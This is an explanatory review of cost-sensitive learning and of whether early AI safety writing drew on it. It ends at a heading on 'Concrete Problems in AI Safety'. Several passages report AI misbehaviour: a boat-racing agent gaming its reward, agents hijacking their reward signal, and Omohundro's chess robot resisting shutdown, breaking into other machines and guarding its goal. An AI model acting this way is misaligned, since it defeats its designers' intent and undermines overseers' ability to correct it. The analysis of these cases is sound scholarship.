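# Cost-sensitive learning in early AI safety writing: what was cited, what was passed over, and what followed

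## What is cost-sensitive learning, and which safety problems might it bear on?

Cost-sensitive learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with mistakes when some are worse than others. Machine learning builds programs by fitting them to examples, and a classifier is a program built this way that assigns each new case to a class, such as fraudulent or legitimate. The usual way to judge a classifier is to count its mistakes, but cost-sensitive learning gives each mistake a cost that reflects how bad it is and adds up the costs. Its mathematics comes from mid-twentieth-century statistics, and machine-learning researchers had published its basic results by 2001.

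AI safety researchers study how AI systems can do harm that their designers did not intend, and how to prevent it. Much of the early writing, from about 2008 to 2018, was about systems that pursue a goal as written when the written goal leaves out something that matters. Work on cost-sensitive learning also begins with an objective that measures the wrong thing. Before asking whether the safety writers drew on this older field, it helps to know what it had to offer them.

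### One classifier, two kinds of error

A program that reads screening scans might give each patient a probability of cancer, which someone must then use to decide whether to call the patient back for tests or send them home. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary biopsy and some bad nights, while a miss can be fatal. Counting errors treats the two mistakes alike, and it is nearly useless when the disease is rare. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a survey of a popular technique for balancing lopsided data, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) describe a mammography data set on which a decision tree reached about 97% accuracy. A program that always predicted the majority class would have scored 97.68% while missing every abnormal case.

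Some vocabulary is needed here. A loss function is the formula that scores a model's output during training, and lower is better. Risk, in the statistician's sense, is the expected value of the loss, meaning its average weighted by probability. A cost matrix is a table that gives the cost of each prediction for each true class. Write c(i,j) for the cost of predicting i when j is true, with 1 for disease and 0 for health. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 50, the matrix for the scan reader is:

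| | Patient is healthy (0) | Patient has cancer (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Program clears the patient (0) | c(0,0) = 0 | c(0,1) = 50 |
| Program raises the alarm (1) | c(1,0) = 1 | c(1,1) = 0 |

The units need not be money. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness as costs, and that six-page conference paper contains the decision rule on which most of the field rests. The derivation is short. Let p be the probability that this patient has cancer. The expected cost of raising the alarm is

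p × c(1,1) + (1 − p) × c(1,0),

and the expected cost of clearing the patient is

p × c(0,1) + (1 − p) × c(0,0).

Raising the alarm is the right choice when the first sum is no larger than the second. Moving the terms in (1 − p) to one side and the terms in p to the other gives

(1 − p) × [c(1,0) − c(0,0)] ≤ p × [c(0,1) − c(1,1)],

and solving for p gives the decision threshold, the probability above which the classifier acts as if the answer were "yes":

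p ≥ [c(1,0) − c(0,0)] / [c(1,0) − c(0,0) + c(0,1) − c(1,1)].

With the costs in the table, the threshold is 1/(1 + 50), or 1/51, about 2%. A patient with a 5% chance of cancer is very likely healthy, but the program should still raise the alarm, because clearing the patient has an expected cost of 2.5 and raising the alarm 0.95. At a 1% chance, the expected costs are 0.50 for clearing the patient and 0.99 for the alarm, so the program should clear the patient. Elkan considered the essence of cost-sensitive learning to be that it can be right to act as if one class is true while believing that another is more probable. SLDS LMU's *Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a set of lecture slides from Munich, gives a more extreme example from banking. Lending to a client who defaults costs 1,000 and turning away one who would have repaid costs 10, so the bank should refuse a loan once the risk of default reaches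 just under 1%.

Elkan's "reasonableness" conditions for a cost matrix require that a wrong label always cost more than the right one, so that c(1,0) > c(0,0) and c(0,1) > c(1,1). If only the first condition fails, the best policy is to label every case positive; if only the second fails, it is to label every case negative. With more than two classes, the optimal policy never needs to make a prediction that costs at least as much as some other prediction whatever the true class is.

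Multiplying every entry by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every entry, changes no decision. For the scan reader, only the ratio of 1 to 50 matters, so whoever chooses the figures doesn't have to state the absolute cost of a false alarm.

Even experts get these tables wrong. Elkan's example is the German credit data, a standard test set that came with a cost matrix. The matrix assigns 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. But refusing an applicant leaves the bank's cash unchanged whether or not that applicant would have repaid, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. Suppose the bank approves one applicant who repays and one who defaults, and refuses one who would have repaid and one who would have defaulted. It gains 1 on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, a net change of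 minus 4. Four good loans would have brought plus 4. The difference between the scenarios is 8, but the published matrix gives 6. The matrix measures the forgone profit and the lost principal from different baselines, so Elkan advised recording benefits instead of costs, measured from the agent's state before the decision. The error doesn't change the decision for a single applicant, since the published matrix and a corrected one both put the threshold for refusal at a default risk of 1/6. But it makes the totals wrong, and therefore any comparison between one population of customers and another.

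Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a fraudulent purchase is worth $20 to the bank, refusing an honest one costs it $20 by annoying the customer, approving an honest one earns it 2% of the purchase amount, and approving a fraudulent one costs it the whole amount. The same algebra then gives a threshold that falls as the purchase gets larger. The bank should refuse a $100 purchase when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $5,000 purchase when it exceeds about 2.3%.

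### Three places to put the costs

An engineer who has chosen a cost matrix can apply it to the training data, the loss function or the final decision.

Reweighting changes the balance of classes in the training data. Most standard algorithms behave as if the threshold were 50%, and Elkan proved how far to shift the proportions so that a 50% threshold on the altered data corresponds to the desired threshold on the real data. For the scan reader, each healthy patient should count 1/50 as much as each sick one. The engineer can set this weight directly if the algorithm accepts weights, and otherwise has to delete healthy examples or duplicate sick ones.

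Changing the loss means multiplying the penalty during training, without changing the data, so that an error on a cancer patient counts 50 times as much as an error on a healthy patient. Moving the threshold changes neither the data nor the training. The classifier learns ordinary probabilities, and the program uses the costs only afterwards, when it compares the predicted probability of cancer, p, with 1/51.

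In simple settings, sampling, moving the threshold and adjusting the cost matrix can give much the same results. Maloof compared them in one domain in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, and all three produced classifiers on the same curve of hits against false alarms. Elkan preferred moving the threshold. He argued that rebalancing had little effect on the Bayesian and decision-tree methods of the day, so it was better to train on the data as they came and apply the costs to the estimated probabilities. This requires reasonably accurate probabilities, which Elkan knew some popular methods didn't produce. Naive Bayes, for instance, tends to rank cases correctly but push their probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The engineer then has to find a working threshold by trial on real data.

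The advice has held up rather well over twenty-five years. SMOTE, the technique that Intharah and colleagues surveyed, rebalances data by creating new examples of the rare class, each at a random point between two real ones. By November 2026, more than 34,000 works had cited the original paper. In the papers that propose them, new variants of SMOTE beat the original in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner. Independent studies found that the gains shrink once the comparison includes a strong learner and a tuned threshold. They also found that resampling damages calibration, which means that about 20% of cases given a 20% probability turn out positive. This is a problem for anyone using a cost matrix, because the threshold formula treats p as the true probability. Intharah and colleagues limit their conclusion to data in tables and acknowledge that oversampling helps in some settings.

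### How far the field had gone by 2001

The field started with the textbook case, which assumes one fixed cost matrix and reliable probabilities. By the end of the 1990s researchers were studying what happens when those assumptions fail, and in 2000 the International Conference on Machine Learning held a workshop on cost-sensitive learning.

Pedro Domingos introduced MetaCost in 1999 because each learning algorithm needed its own, often difficult, modification to take costs into account. MetaCost works with any classifier and doesn't require changes to its internals. It trains many copies of the classifier on random resamples of the data, combines their outputs into class probabilities for each training example, relabels every example with the class that has the lowest expected cost, and trains one final classifier on the new labels. A scan with a 5% chance of cancer would thus be labeled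 as cancer for the final training. According to the software documentation in Waikato's *Metacost*, applying the costs directly to the combined output of the many copies should give similar results. The advantage of MetaCost is that it produces a single classifier, which runs faster and can be read if the underlying method is readable.

A year later Turney, in *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning*, tried to list every kind of cost that a learning system can incur. Wrong predictions were the first of nine. Others were the costs of tests (such as the price of a blood test), of a teacher who supplies correct labels, of computation, of gathering cases, and of the human labour of preparing data. Some entries resemble later safety writing. The cost of a test can depend on its side effects, as when a patient is allergic to the dye used in a radiological procedure. There is a cost of intervention,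 for systems that use what they have learned to change a process, and a cost of "unwanted achievements", for when the intervention fails to bring about the intended result. Turney also observed that people are often unsure of the costs and that a probability distribution over possible costs can represent this uncertainty, but assumed for ease of exposition that the costs were known.

*Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2001) addresses the many applications in which the cost differs from case to case and nobody knows it beforehand, so the system has to estimate the cost as well as the probability. This is difficult because the cases with known costs are not typical. A charity that wants to predict the size of donations has figures only for people who gave, and they differ from people who did not. Economists call this sample selection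 bias, and Zadrozny and Elkan adapted the solution for which James Heckman had won a Nobel prize. Their methods did well against MetaCost on a difficult data set from a 1998 data-mining contest.

*Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* (Provost and Fawcett, 2001) is about building a classifier before anyone knows what its errors will cost, or when the current costs are known but expected to change. Provost and Fawcett wrote that it is hard to imagine a domain in which the two kinds of error matter equally; calling a poisonous mushroom edible, for example, is far worse than calling an edible one poisonous. But the exact ratio of the costs is seldom known. Their method plots each classifier as a point, with its false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and its hit rate on the vertical axis. Any assumption about costs and class frequencies defines a family of parallel lines on this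 plot, and all classifiers on the same line have the same expected cost. The slope of the lines is the cost of a false alarm times the frequency of negatives, divided by the cost of a miss times the frequency of positives. If there are five negatives for every positive and the costs are equal, the slope is 5. If a miss instead costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the slope falls to 1/5, and a different classifier may have the lowest expected cost.

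A classifier can be optimal under some set of costs only if it lies on the convex hull, the outer boundary of the plotted points. The engineer can therefore discard the other classifiers without knowing the costs, keep those on the hull as a hybrid system, and choose among them when the costs become clear. The method still requires someone to name the kinds of error in advance.

### Permission to abstain

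A doctor who is unsure asks a colleague. The reject option gives a classifier a similar way out by allowing it to abstain, at a stated cost, when it is too unsure. Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and abstaining costs d. Let q be the probability of the most likely class. Answering has an expected cost of 1 − q, since that is the chance of being wrong, and abstaining costs d regardless. Abstaining is therefore better when 1 − q > d, or

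q < 1 − d.

If abstaining costs a tenth as much as an error, the classifier should answer only when the most likely class has a probability of at least 90%. With two classes, abstaining is useful only if it costs less than half as much as an error, because the more likely class always has a probability of at least 50%.

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation who worked on machines that read printed characters. It is closely related to Elkan's threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) showed that, for two classes, the rule can be reproduced exactly with two ordinary cost-sensitive classifiers, one with its threshold at d and the other at 1 − d. The system gives the classifiers' answer when they agree and abstains when they disagree.

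Turney's taxonomy expresses the same idea as an extra row in the cost matrix for the answer "unknown". Suppose the scan reader has such a row, and referral to a radiologist costs 0.5 whatever the truth. If p is the patient's chance of cancer, the alarm has an expected cost of 1 − p, clearing the patient 50p, and referral 0.5. Referral therefore has the lowest expected cost when p is between 1% and 50%. The program can clear patients below that range and raise the alarm for those above it without a radiologist.

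Chow's rule cannot check the probabilities that go into it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons to abstain. The first is ambiguity, where the classes overlap in some region of the data or the model is too crude to tell them apart there. The second is novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the training set. Chow's rule handles ambiguity well if the model's probabilities are sound. But the model may give a novel case a confident and wrong probability, and then the rule does not abstain. A common remedy is a separate filter that compares each case with the training data before it reaches the classifier.

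This old rule has a new use in discouraging language models from guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores a model's reply to a factual question at 1 − τ if it is correct, −τ if it is wrong and 0 if the model abstains, so answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds τ. This is Chow's rule with τ in place of 1 − d. Stating such a rule to a model evidently does not ensure that the model acts on it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether small open models follow an equivalent rule when the prompt states it. With the threshold at 75%, adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%, but moving the threshold between 50% and 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Even when Moon supplied the probability of being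 correct, so that the models had only to compare two numbers, they averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring it.

### The common ancestor

These ideas come from statistical decision theory, the general theory of choosing actions under uncertainty to keep expected loss low, which Abraham Wald had put in its standard form by 1950. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, applied it to reading smudged print. The designer fixes in advance a function that measures the consequences of each decision, and the optimal machine minimises the expected risk. Highleyman (1962) described pattern recognition in the same terms, with one loss for errors and a smaller one for rejections. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out how the error rate falls as a machine abstains more. Provost and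 Fawcett took their tools from decision analysis and from signal detection theory, which physicians had long used to evaluate diagnostic tests. Economists and philosophers do the same calculation with expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good an action's outcomes are. Since a cost is a benefit with the sign reversed, minimising expected cost is the same as maximising expected utility. A safety writer could therefore arrive at every formula above without reading any work on cost-sensitive learning.

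### The problems on the safety side

Cost-sensitive learning might help with three problems from the safety literature. They are simple to define, but it is harder to tell whether a cost matrix could express them.

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on the written objective in a way that defeats its purpose. The best-known cases come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a score set by a reward function. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI described an agent they had trained on a boat-racing video game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets as they reappeared, and never finished the race.

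A negative side effect is harm to something that the written objective does not mention. If a robot's objective covers only delivering a box to the far side of a room, the objective gives it no reason to steer around a vase in its path.

Value specification is the problem of telling or teaching an AI system what people want. A household assistant for an elderly man should keep him safe, but he also wants to cook his own meals and climb the stairs by himself. He probably could not say how much risk he would accept for how much independence, and neither could his family.

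### What counts as contact

A safety text can cite cost-sensitive learning, use it without citation, or do neither. Cost-sensitive learning is *cited* if the reference list includes at least one work on learning with unequal error costs. Work on the reject option counts if abstaining has a stated cost. It is *used without citation* if the text assigns different costs to different prediction errors, or derives a threshold from those costs, but cites no such work. For example, a text might set an alarm to go off at a low probability because misses are worse than false alarms. If neither applies, cost-sensitive learning is *absent*.

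The last two grades need to be separated carefully because of the common ancestor. Nearly every early safety text describes agents that maximise expected utility, so if that were enough for "used without citation", the grade would cover almost all of them. The grade therefore requires a text to put costs on prediction errors specifically, and general talk of utility does not count.

If a reference list includes Elkan's paper, the author knew of the paper and thought it worth naming, though perhaps only in passing. Showing that the author did not cite it requires checking the whole list, and even then its absence is little evidence of what the author knew. The threshold takes a few lines of algebra and appears in lecture courses, and people seldom cite what they learned as students. Conference papers also have page limits. Much early safety writing appeared on blogs, where writers used links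 in place of references and presented many ideas without either.

A missing citation also needs no special explanation, because neighbouring fields often overlook each other's work. Turney found an example in machine learning, where all the papers on learning with test costs before 1995 had left out the cost of a wrong diagnosis. Decision theorists generally weighed that cost against the cost of a medical test, since there is no other way to tell whether the test is worth its price.

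## What did safety writing before 2016 cite?

Before AI safety was a field of its own, Weld and Etzioni (1994), at the University of Washington, asked how to keep a planning program, which searches for a sequence of actions that will reach a goal, from doing damage while it follows orders. The title of their paper, *The First Law of Robotics*, refers to science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure people or, by doing nothing, let them come to harm. In one of their examples, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

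Today's safety researchers would call these negative side effects. Weld and Etzioni addressed them by giving the planner two kinds of constraint. A "dont-disturb" constraint names a condition that the program must never make false, even if a person orders it to. A "restore" constraint covers changes that the program may make along the way but should undo at the end, such as leaving a file uncompressed, and direct orders take priority over it. Suppose the program must never delete a file that has no copy on tape. When the planner considers deleting such a file, it checks each effect of the action against the constraint and finds a conflict. It can then drop the deletion or copy the file to tape first.

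Weld and Etzioni also considered giving the agent a utility function, which scores the possible states of the world, but rejected it because it would take too much computation. A planner with constraints can stop at the first plan that reaches the goal without breaking any of them, while a planner that maximises utility may have to examine every plan to find the best one. They admitted that constraints can express less than a utility function, which matters when reaching a goal requires some harm and the agent must decide how much to accept. Their list of open problems includes how to handle trade-offs without "expensive decision theoretic techniques".

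A constraint that nothing can override works like an infinite cost. This was workable in their setting because they assumed the agent has complete information and its actions have fully predictable effects. When effects are uncertain, any nonzero probability of violating the constraint carries an infinite expected cost, and an agent that avoided all such risks could do very little.

Their reference list is almost entirely work on planning and related areas of AI, plus Asimov's story and a survey of software safety. They do not cite cost-sensitive learning, and their planner makes no predictions whose errors could have a cost, so the grade is "absent". Most of the standard papers on cost-sensitive learning had not been written by 1994, although Chow's work on the reject option had.

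### From constraints to utility functions

Later safety writers mostly took up the option that Weld and Etzioni had set aside. They wanted to know what a far more capable system would do with whatever objective it had, rather than how to get a planner to run on the computers of the day.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would show certain dangerous tendencies unless their designers deliberately counteracted them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a ten-minute presentation of the paper, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then play no more games. It has a reason to break into other machines, because they would let it play more and better chess. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because a later version with a different goal might not play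 chess at all. Omohundro modeled such a system as an agent with a utility function, an approach taken from microeconomics. The talk does not assign costs to prediction errors.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, published the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* in 2008. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) explained that, as far as he could tell, there were no major works on the subject to cite. He drew instead on psychology, evolutionary biology and probability theory. For example, he cited an experiment in which people heard stories about a supercomputer that could attend to everything at once, but still pictured it doing one thing at a time, as a person would. He divided failures into philosophical ones, in which the programmers choose the wrong target, and technical ones, in which their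 code does not do what they think it does. One example of a philosophical failure is building an AI to bring about the programmers' favourite political system in the mistaken belief that it will make people happy. He described this example in the language of Bayesian decision theory, which also underlies cost matrices.

Yudkowsky (2011), in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, argued that no simple design would make a superintelligent system safe and that the system would have to learn human values in detail. The conference version has nine references, none of them about cost-sensitive learning. They include an online collection of programmers' blunders, Omohundro's paper and an ethics textbook.

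The same year, Daniel Dewey argued in *Learning What to Value* that an agent that aims to maximise reward will pursue the reward itself, whatever people meant it to encourage. Dewey proposed a "value learner", which starts out unsure what its utility function should be. It gives each candidate function a probability, updates the probabilities with new evidence, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility averaged over the candidates. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm drew on Dewey in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) when they set aside reward-maximising agents, which might hijack their own reward, and considered agents that value states of the world instead.

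Turney had suggested something similar for classifiers in 2000, a probability distribution over the possible costs of an error. For a single decision, only the average cost matters, so a designer who thinks a miss is equally likely to cost 20 or 80 should use 50. Dewey's agent acts many times and can learn about the true utilities between actions, so it may benefit from finding out more before doing anything drastic.

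Three works from 2014 built on these arguments. *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, brought them to a wide readership. Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, an AI with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. *The Value Learning Problem*, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the new name of Yudkowsky's institute), was about systems that learn what to value from labelled examples, a problem close to ordinary classification. Soares also wanted such a system to notice when its examples were ambiguous and ask a person, much as a classifier with a reject option declines to classify a difficult case. Soares and Benja Fallenstein also wrote the institute's technical agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, much of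 which is about decision theory and logic.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) wrote *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* for AI researchers in general. The article first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015 and set out the research that an open letter with over 8,000 signatures had called for.

The table uses "absent" only where both the argument and the complete reference list support that label. "Not cited" is based on the reference list alone, and "open" means the question has not yet been settled using a complete list.

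| Text | Concern about objectives | Draws mainly on | Cost-sensitive learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld and Etzioni, 1994 | Orders leave out the harm that an agent can do while obeying | AI planning | Absent |
| Omohundro, 2008 | Almost any goal gives a reason to seek resources and resist shutdown | Microeconomics | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Programmers choose the wrong target or miss the right one | Psychology, evolutionary biology, probability | Open |
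| Yudkowsky, 2011 | Simple goals leave out most of what people value | Earlier safety writing, ethics | Not cited |
| Dewey, 2011 | Reward maximisers pursue the reward itself | Theory of reinforcement-learning agents | Open |
| Bostrom, 2014 | A literal reading of a goal can defeat its purpose | Philosophy, economics, earlier safety writing | Open |
| Soares, 2014 | Nobody can write out human values in full | Earlier safety writing, preference learning | Open |
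| Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | Theory does not yet explain how to build a reliable agent | Decision theory, logic | Open |
| Russell and colleagues, 2015 | A system can meet its specification and still behave badly | AI, law, economics, software verification | Absent |

### Expected utility and expected cost

Most of these writers picture an advanced AI as an agent that maximises expected utility. The usual justification is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It is about choices between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a known probability for each. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences satisfy four axioms:

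- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of a third lottery does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

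If all four hold, there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to every outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. In symbols, A is at least as good as B exactly when

Σ P_A(x) × u(x) ≥ Σ P_B(x) × u(x),

where P_A(x) is the probability of outcome x under lottery A. As with a cost matrix, rescaling or shifting all the numbers together changes no decision. The continuity axiom rules out infinite costs, so an agent with Weld and Etzioni's absolute constraints would not satisfy it once its actions had uncertain effects.

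The proof includes a method for finding the numbers. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. For any outcome in between, there is a gamble between the best and the worst that the agent considers exactly as good. The outcome's utility is the probability of getting the best outcome in that gamble. A separate line of research, utility elicitation, studies how to get these numbers from people.

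This recipe turns the scan reader's cost matrix into a utility function. Since a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, a certain false alarm is exactly as bad as a 2% chance of a miss with a 98% chance of a correct reading. The utilities are 1 for a correct reading, 0.98 for a false alarm and 0 for a miss. If p is the chance of cancer, raising the alarm has an expected utility of p + 0.98 × (1 − p), and clearing the patient has an expected utility of 1 − p. The alarm is at least as good when

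p + 0.98 × (1 − p) ≥ 1 − p,

which gives p ≥ 0.02/1.02, or 1/51. This is the same threshold that Elkan's formula gave.

So the two calculations are the same when a program makes one decision about a case whose true class is already settled, but they differ when the program can affect the facts. A classifier uses the probability that a patient has cancer given the scan, which is the same whatever the classifier decides. An agent that acts in the world has to use the probability of each outcome given its own action.

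The scan reader's matrix assigns a cost of 0 both to clearing a healthy patient and to catching a cancer, although the patient with cancer is far worse off. This is harmless when the program only reads scans, because it cannot influence who is ill. Adding a cost of 1,000 for every case of cancer, caught or missed, would leave the threshold at 1/51. But the matrix would be dangerous as a goal for running a clinic, where the program could also choose whom to invite for screening. The program would do best to invite only people whose scans are easy to read, and a sick person with a difficult scan would never be examined.

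The two groups of writers also asked different questions about the formula. Elkan took the costs as given and worked out the best decision, and Zadrozny and Elkan estimated them from data. Omohundro asked what an agent might do to its own utility function. The chess robot has a register that records how many games it has won. If the robot's utility is the number in that register, it can increase the number without playing chess. Omohundro thought that this problem disappears if the utility function refers to what should happen in the world. Elkan's classifiers cannot alter their cost matrices, so the problem doesn't arise for them.

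Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed what follows if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, and Leonard Savage generalised the theory in 1954, as Naudé (2023) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*. The theorem does not show that an agent's preferences will satisfy the axioms. Omohundro argued that those of advanced AI systems eventually would, because an agent whose preferences violate the axioms is open to exploitation. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up anywhere better. A self-improving system would look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them if doing so did not take too many resources.

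*AI prediction case study 5*, a review of Omohundro's paper posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that the theorem does not directly imply any of this, because an agent may be exploitable in certain circumstances without being driven to become a utility maximiser. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines the argument in detail and concludes that it fails, though in an instructive way. Whether or not Omohundro's argument succeeds, it reaches the maximising agent through economics and does not need a theory of classification errors.

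### The tanks and the smiling faces

Yudkowsky's chapter contains two stories about classifiers, the natural places to look for a use of unequal error costs. In the first, the US Army wants a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers train it on 50 photos of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it correctly classifies all 100 photos they kept back for testing. But when the Pentagon tries the network on its own photos, the results are no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

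Suppose that missing a tank is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The network made no mistakes on the researchers' 200 photos, so its total cost on them is zero whatever cost they assign to each mistake. Giving the tank photos extra weight in training would not have made the network learn to detect tanks, because the weather already separated the two sets perfectly. Applying the cost matrix after training would not help either. If half of the Pentagon's photos contain tanks and the network's answers carry no information, the policy with the lowest expected cost is to ignore the network and treat every photo as showing a tank. The network failed at generalisation, which means doing well on cases outside the training data, and the costs assigned to its errors did not cause that failure.

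The story is probably not true, and Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that it might not be. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collected versions going back to 1992 but found no original source. In some versions the network responds to the angle of the shadows or to differences in how two rolls of film were developed, and in one it is supposed to tell real tanks from plywood ones. Branwen traces the legend to a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s, about a project whose researchers had taken care to avoid the problem. A similar story, about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, has a documented source, but the researchers trained that classifier badly on purpose to see whether people would notice. Branwen accepts that biased data are a real problem but thinks safety writers would do better to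 focus on larger risks, such as AI systems that optimise the wrong utility function.

The second story is closer to that concern. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building superintelligent machines that value human happiness, which they would recognise from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if a network that had learned to tell smiles from frowns also classified a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. A powerful enough AI might then fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard was the first to object to this scenario, and Richard Loosemore later attacked it in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*.

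In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of caring more about drama than truth and of confusing reinforcement learning with one particular kind of neural network. Hibbard's main point, which Yudkowsky quoted in the 2008 blog post *Magical Categories*, was that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human, and that a smiley face would not fool it. Yudkowsky replied that a young AI cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody gets the chance to label one "not a smile", and that by the time it can make them, correcting it is no longer possible.

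Assigning an enormous penalty to mistaking a molecular smiley face for a smile wouldn't prevent this, because the penalty works by giving more weight to examples of that mistake, and the training data contain none. If the designer had thought of the case and added correctly labelled pictures of it, those might have been enough without any extra weight. Also, instead of receiving cases at random, as a scan reader does, the AI searches for whatever the recogniser scores highest, and a strong search is likely to find the recogniser's mistakes.

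Error costs are somewhat relevant here, because mistaking molecules for happy people would be a catastrophe, while overlooking a real smile would matter very little. A careful designer would therefore make the AI act only when the recogniser's confidence was very high. This helps if its confidence is lower for molecular smiley faces than for real smiles. In Yudkowsky's scenario it classifies both with equal confidence, so even a threshold of 99.9% might let the molecular ones through. Both stories are mainly about generalisation, and a writer could tell either without needing to consult the literature on error costs.

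### An agenda with 85 references

Of the safety texts from this period, the one by Russell and colleagues was the most likely to cite cost-sensitive learning. Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and he and his colleagues thank Tom Dietterich, who had published on evaluating cost-sensitive classifiers in 2000. They also covered many more topics than the other safety writers, including unemployment, autonomous weapons and computer security.

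Russell and colleagues list 85 references, including about a dozen works each on the economy, on law and ethics, on verifying software and robots, and on the foundations of reasoning and decision-making. The list includes Weld and Etzioni, Omohundro, Bostrom and Soares. None of the works they cite, whether in the list or only in the text, is about learning with unequal error costs or abstaining at a stated cost. The closest is a dissertation from 2000 on detecting intruders in computer systems, where false alarms and misses are a constant concern, but they cite it as an example of machine learning in security.

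They doubted that anyone could write out human preferences for a system that acts across many domains. They gave the example of a utility function that covers an entire body of law. Even a literal version would be far out of reach, and it would work poorly because legislators write laws for human readers who already share most of the background values. They also expected capable agents to manipulate their reward signals, an effect similar to Goodhart's law. They therefore favoured systems that learn values, and suggested inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what a person wants from what that person does.

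As an alternative they cited a 2005 paper on preference learning by Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani. Its method uses comparisons, such as a person's choice of one item over another. It assumes that each item has a hidden value and that the person is more likely to choose an item the further its value exceeds the other's. It then infers the values from the choices, which produces something like a utility function. Cost-sensitive learning assumes that such values are already known.

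The passage that comes closest to a cost matrix is a question about self-driving cars. Russell and colleagues asked how a car should weigh a small probability of injuring someone against the near-certainty of a large material cost. Suppose the car can swerve, with a 95% chance of doing $80,000 of damage to a parked truck, or stay on course, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring a pedestrian. Let H be the cost of the injury. Swerving has the lower expected cost when

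0.001 × H > 0.95 × $80,000,

that is, when H is more than $76 million.

The calculation is trivial once someone has chosen H, and Russell and colleagues were interested in how to choose it. They put the question under machine ethics, and asked how lawyers, ethicists and policymakers should involve the public and whether national standards should govern such trade-offs. That is sensible, since no learning algorithm can determine what an injury is worth. But estimating the chance of injury is a technical problem. If the true chance is 1 in 100 and the car estimates it at 1 in 1,000, the car will swerve only if H is above $76 million, when it should swerve if H is above $7.6 million. With H set at $10 million, it would stay on course when it should swerve. Estimating small probabilities accurately when one error is far worse than another is a standard problem in cost-sensitive learning, but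 they don't discuss it in their section on computer science.

The section on "control" calls for research on when an automated system should hand over to a person, and on how to use human judgment on the decisions where it is most valuable. The first question is much like the one that the reject option addresses, and Chow's rule is a simple answer to it. The section instead cites work on how people supervise automated systems, which engineers had studied for decades without needing Chow's rule.

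They did reason from unequal costs once, to justify the research itself. They argued that spending a modest amount on AI safety makes sense even if very capable AI is unlikely to arrive soon, just as home insurance makes sense although most houses never burn down. If a fire would cost $300,000 and the insurance costs $600, then on expected cost alone the policy is worth buying once the risk of fire exceeds 0.2%. The grade remains "absent" because this is ordinary expected-utility reasoning about funding, not about errors that a learning system might make. A generous reader might still count it as use without citation, since it has the same form as the scan reader's threshold.

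## What does the bibliography of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" show?

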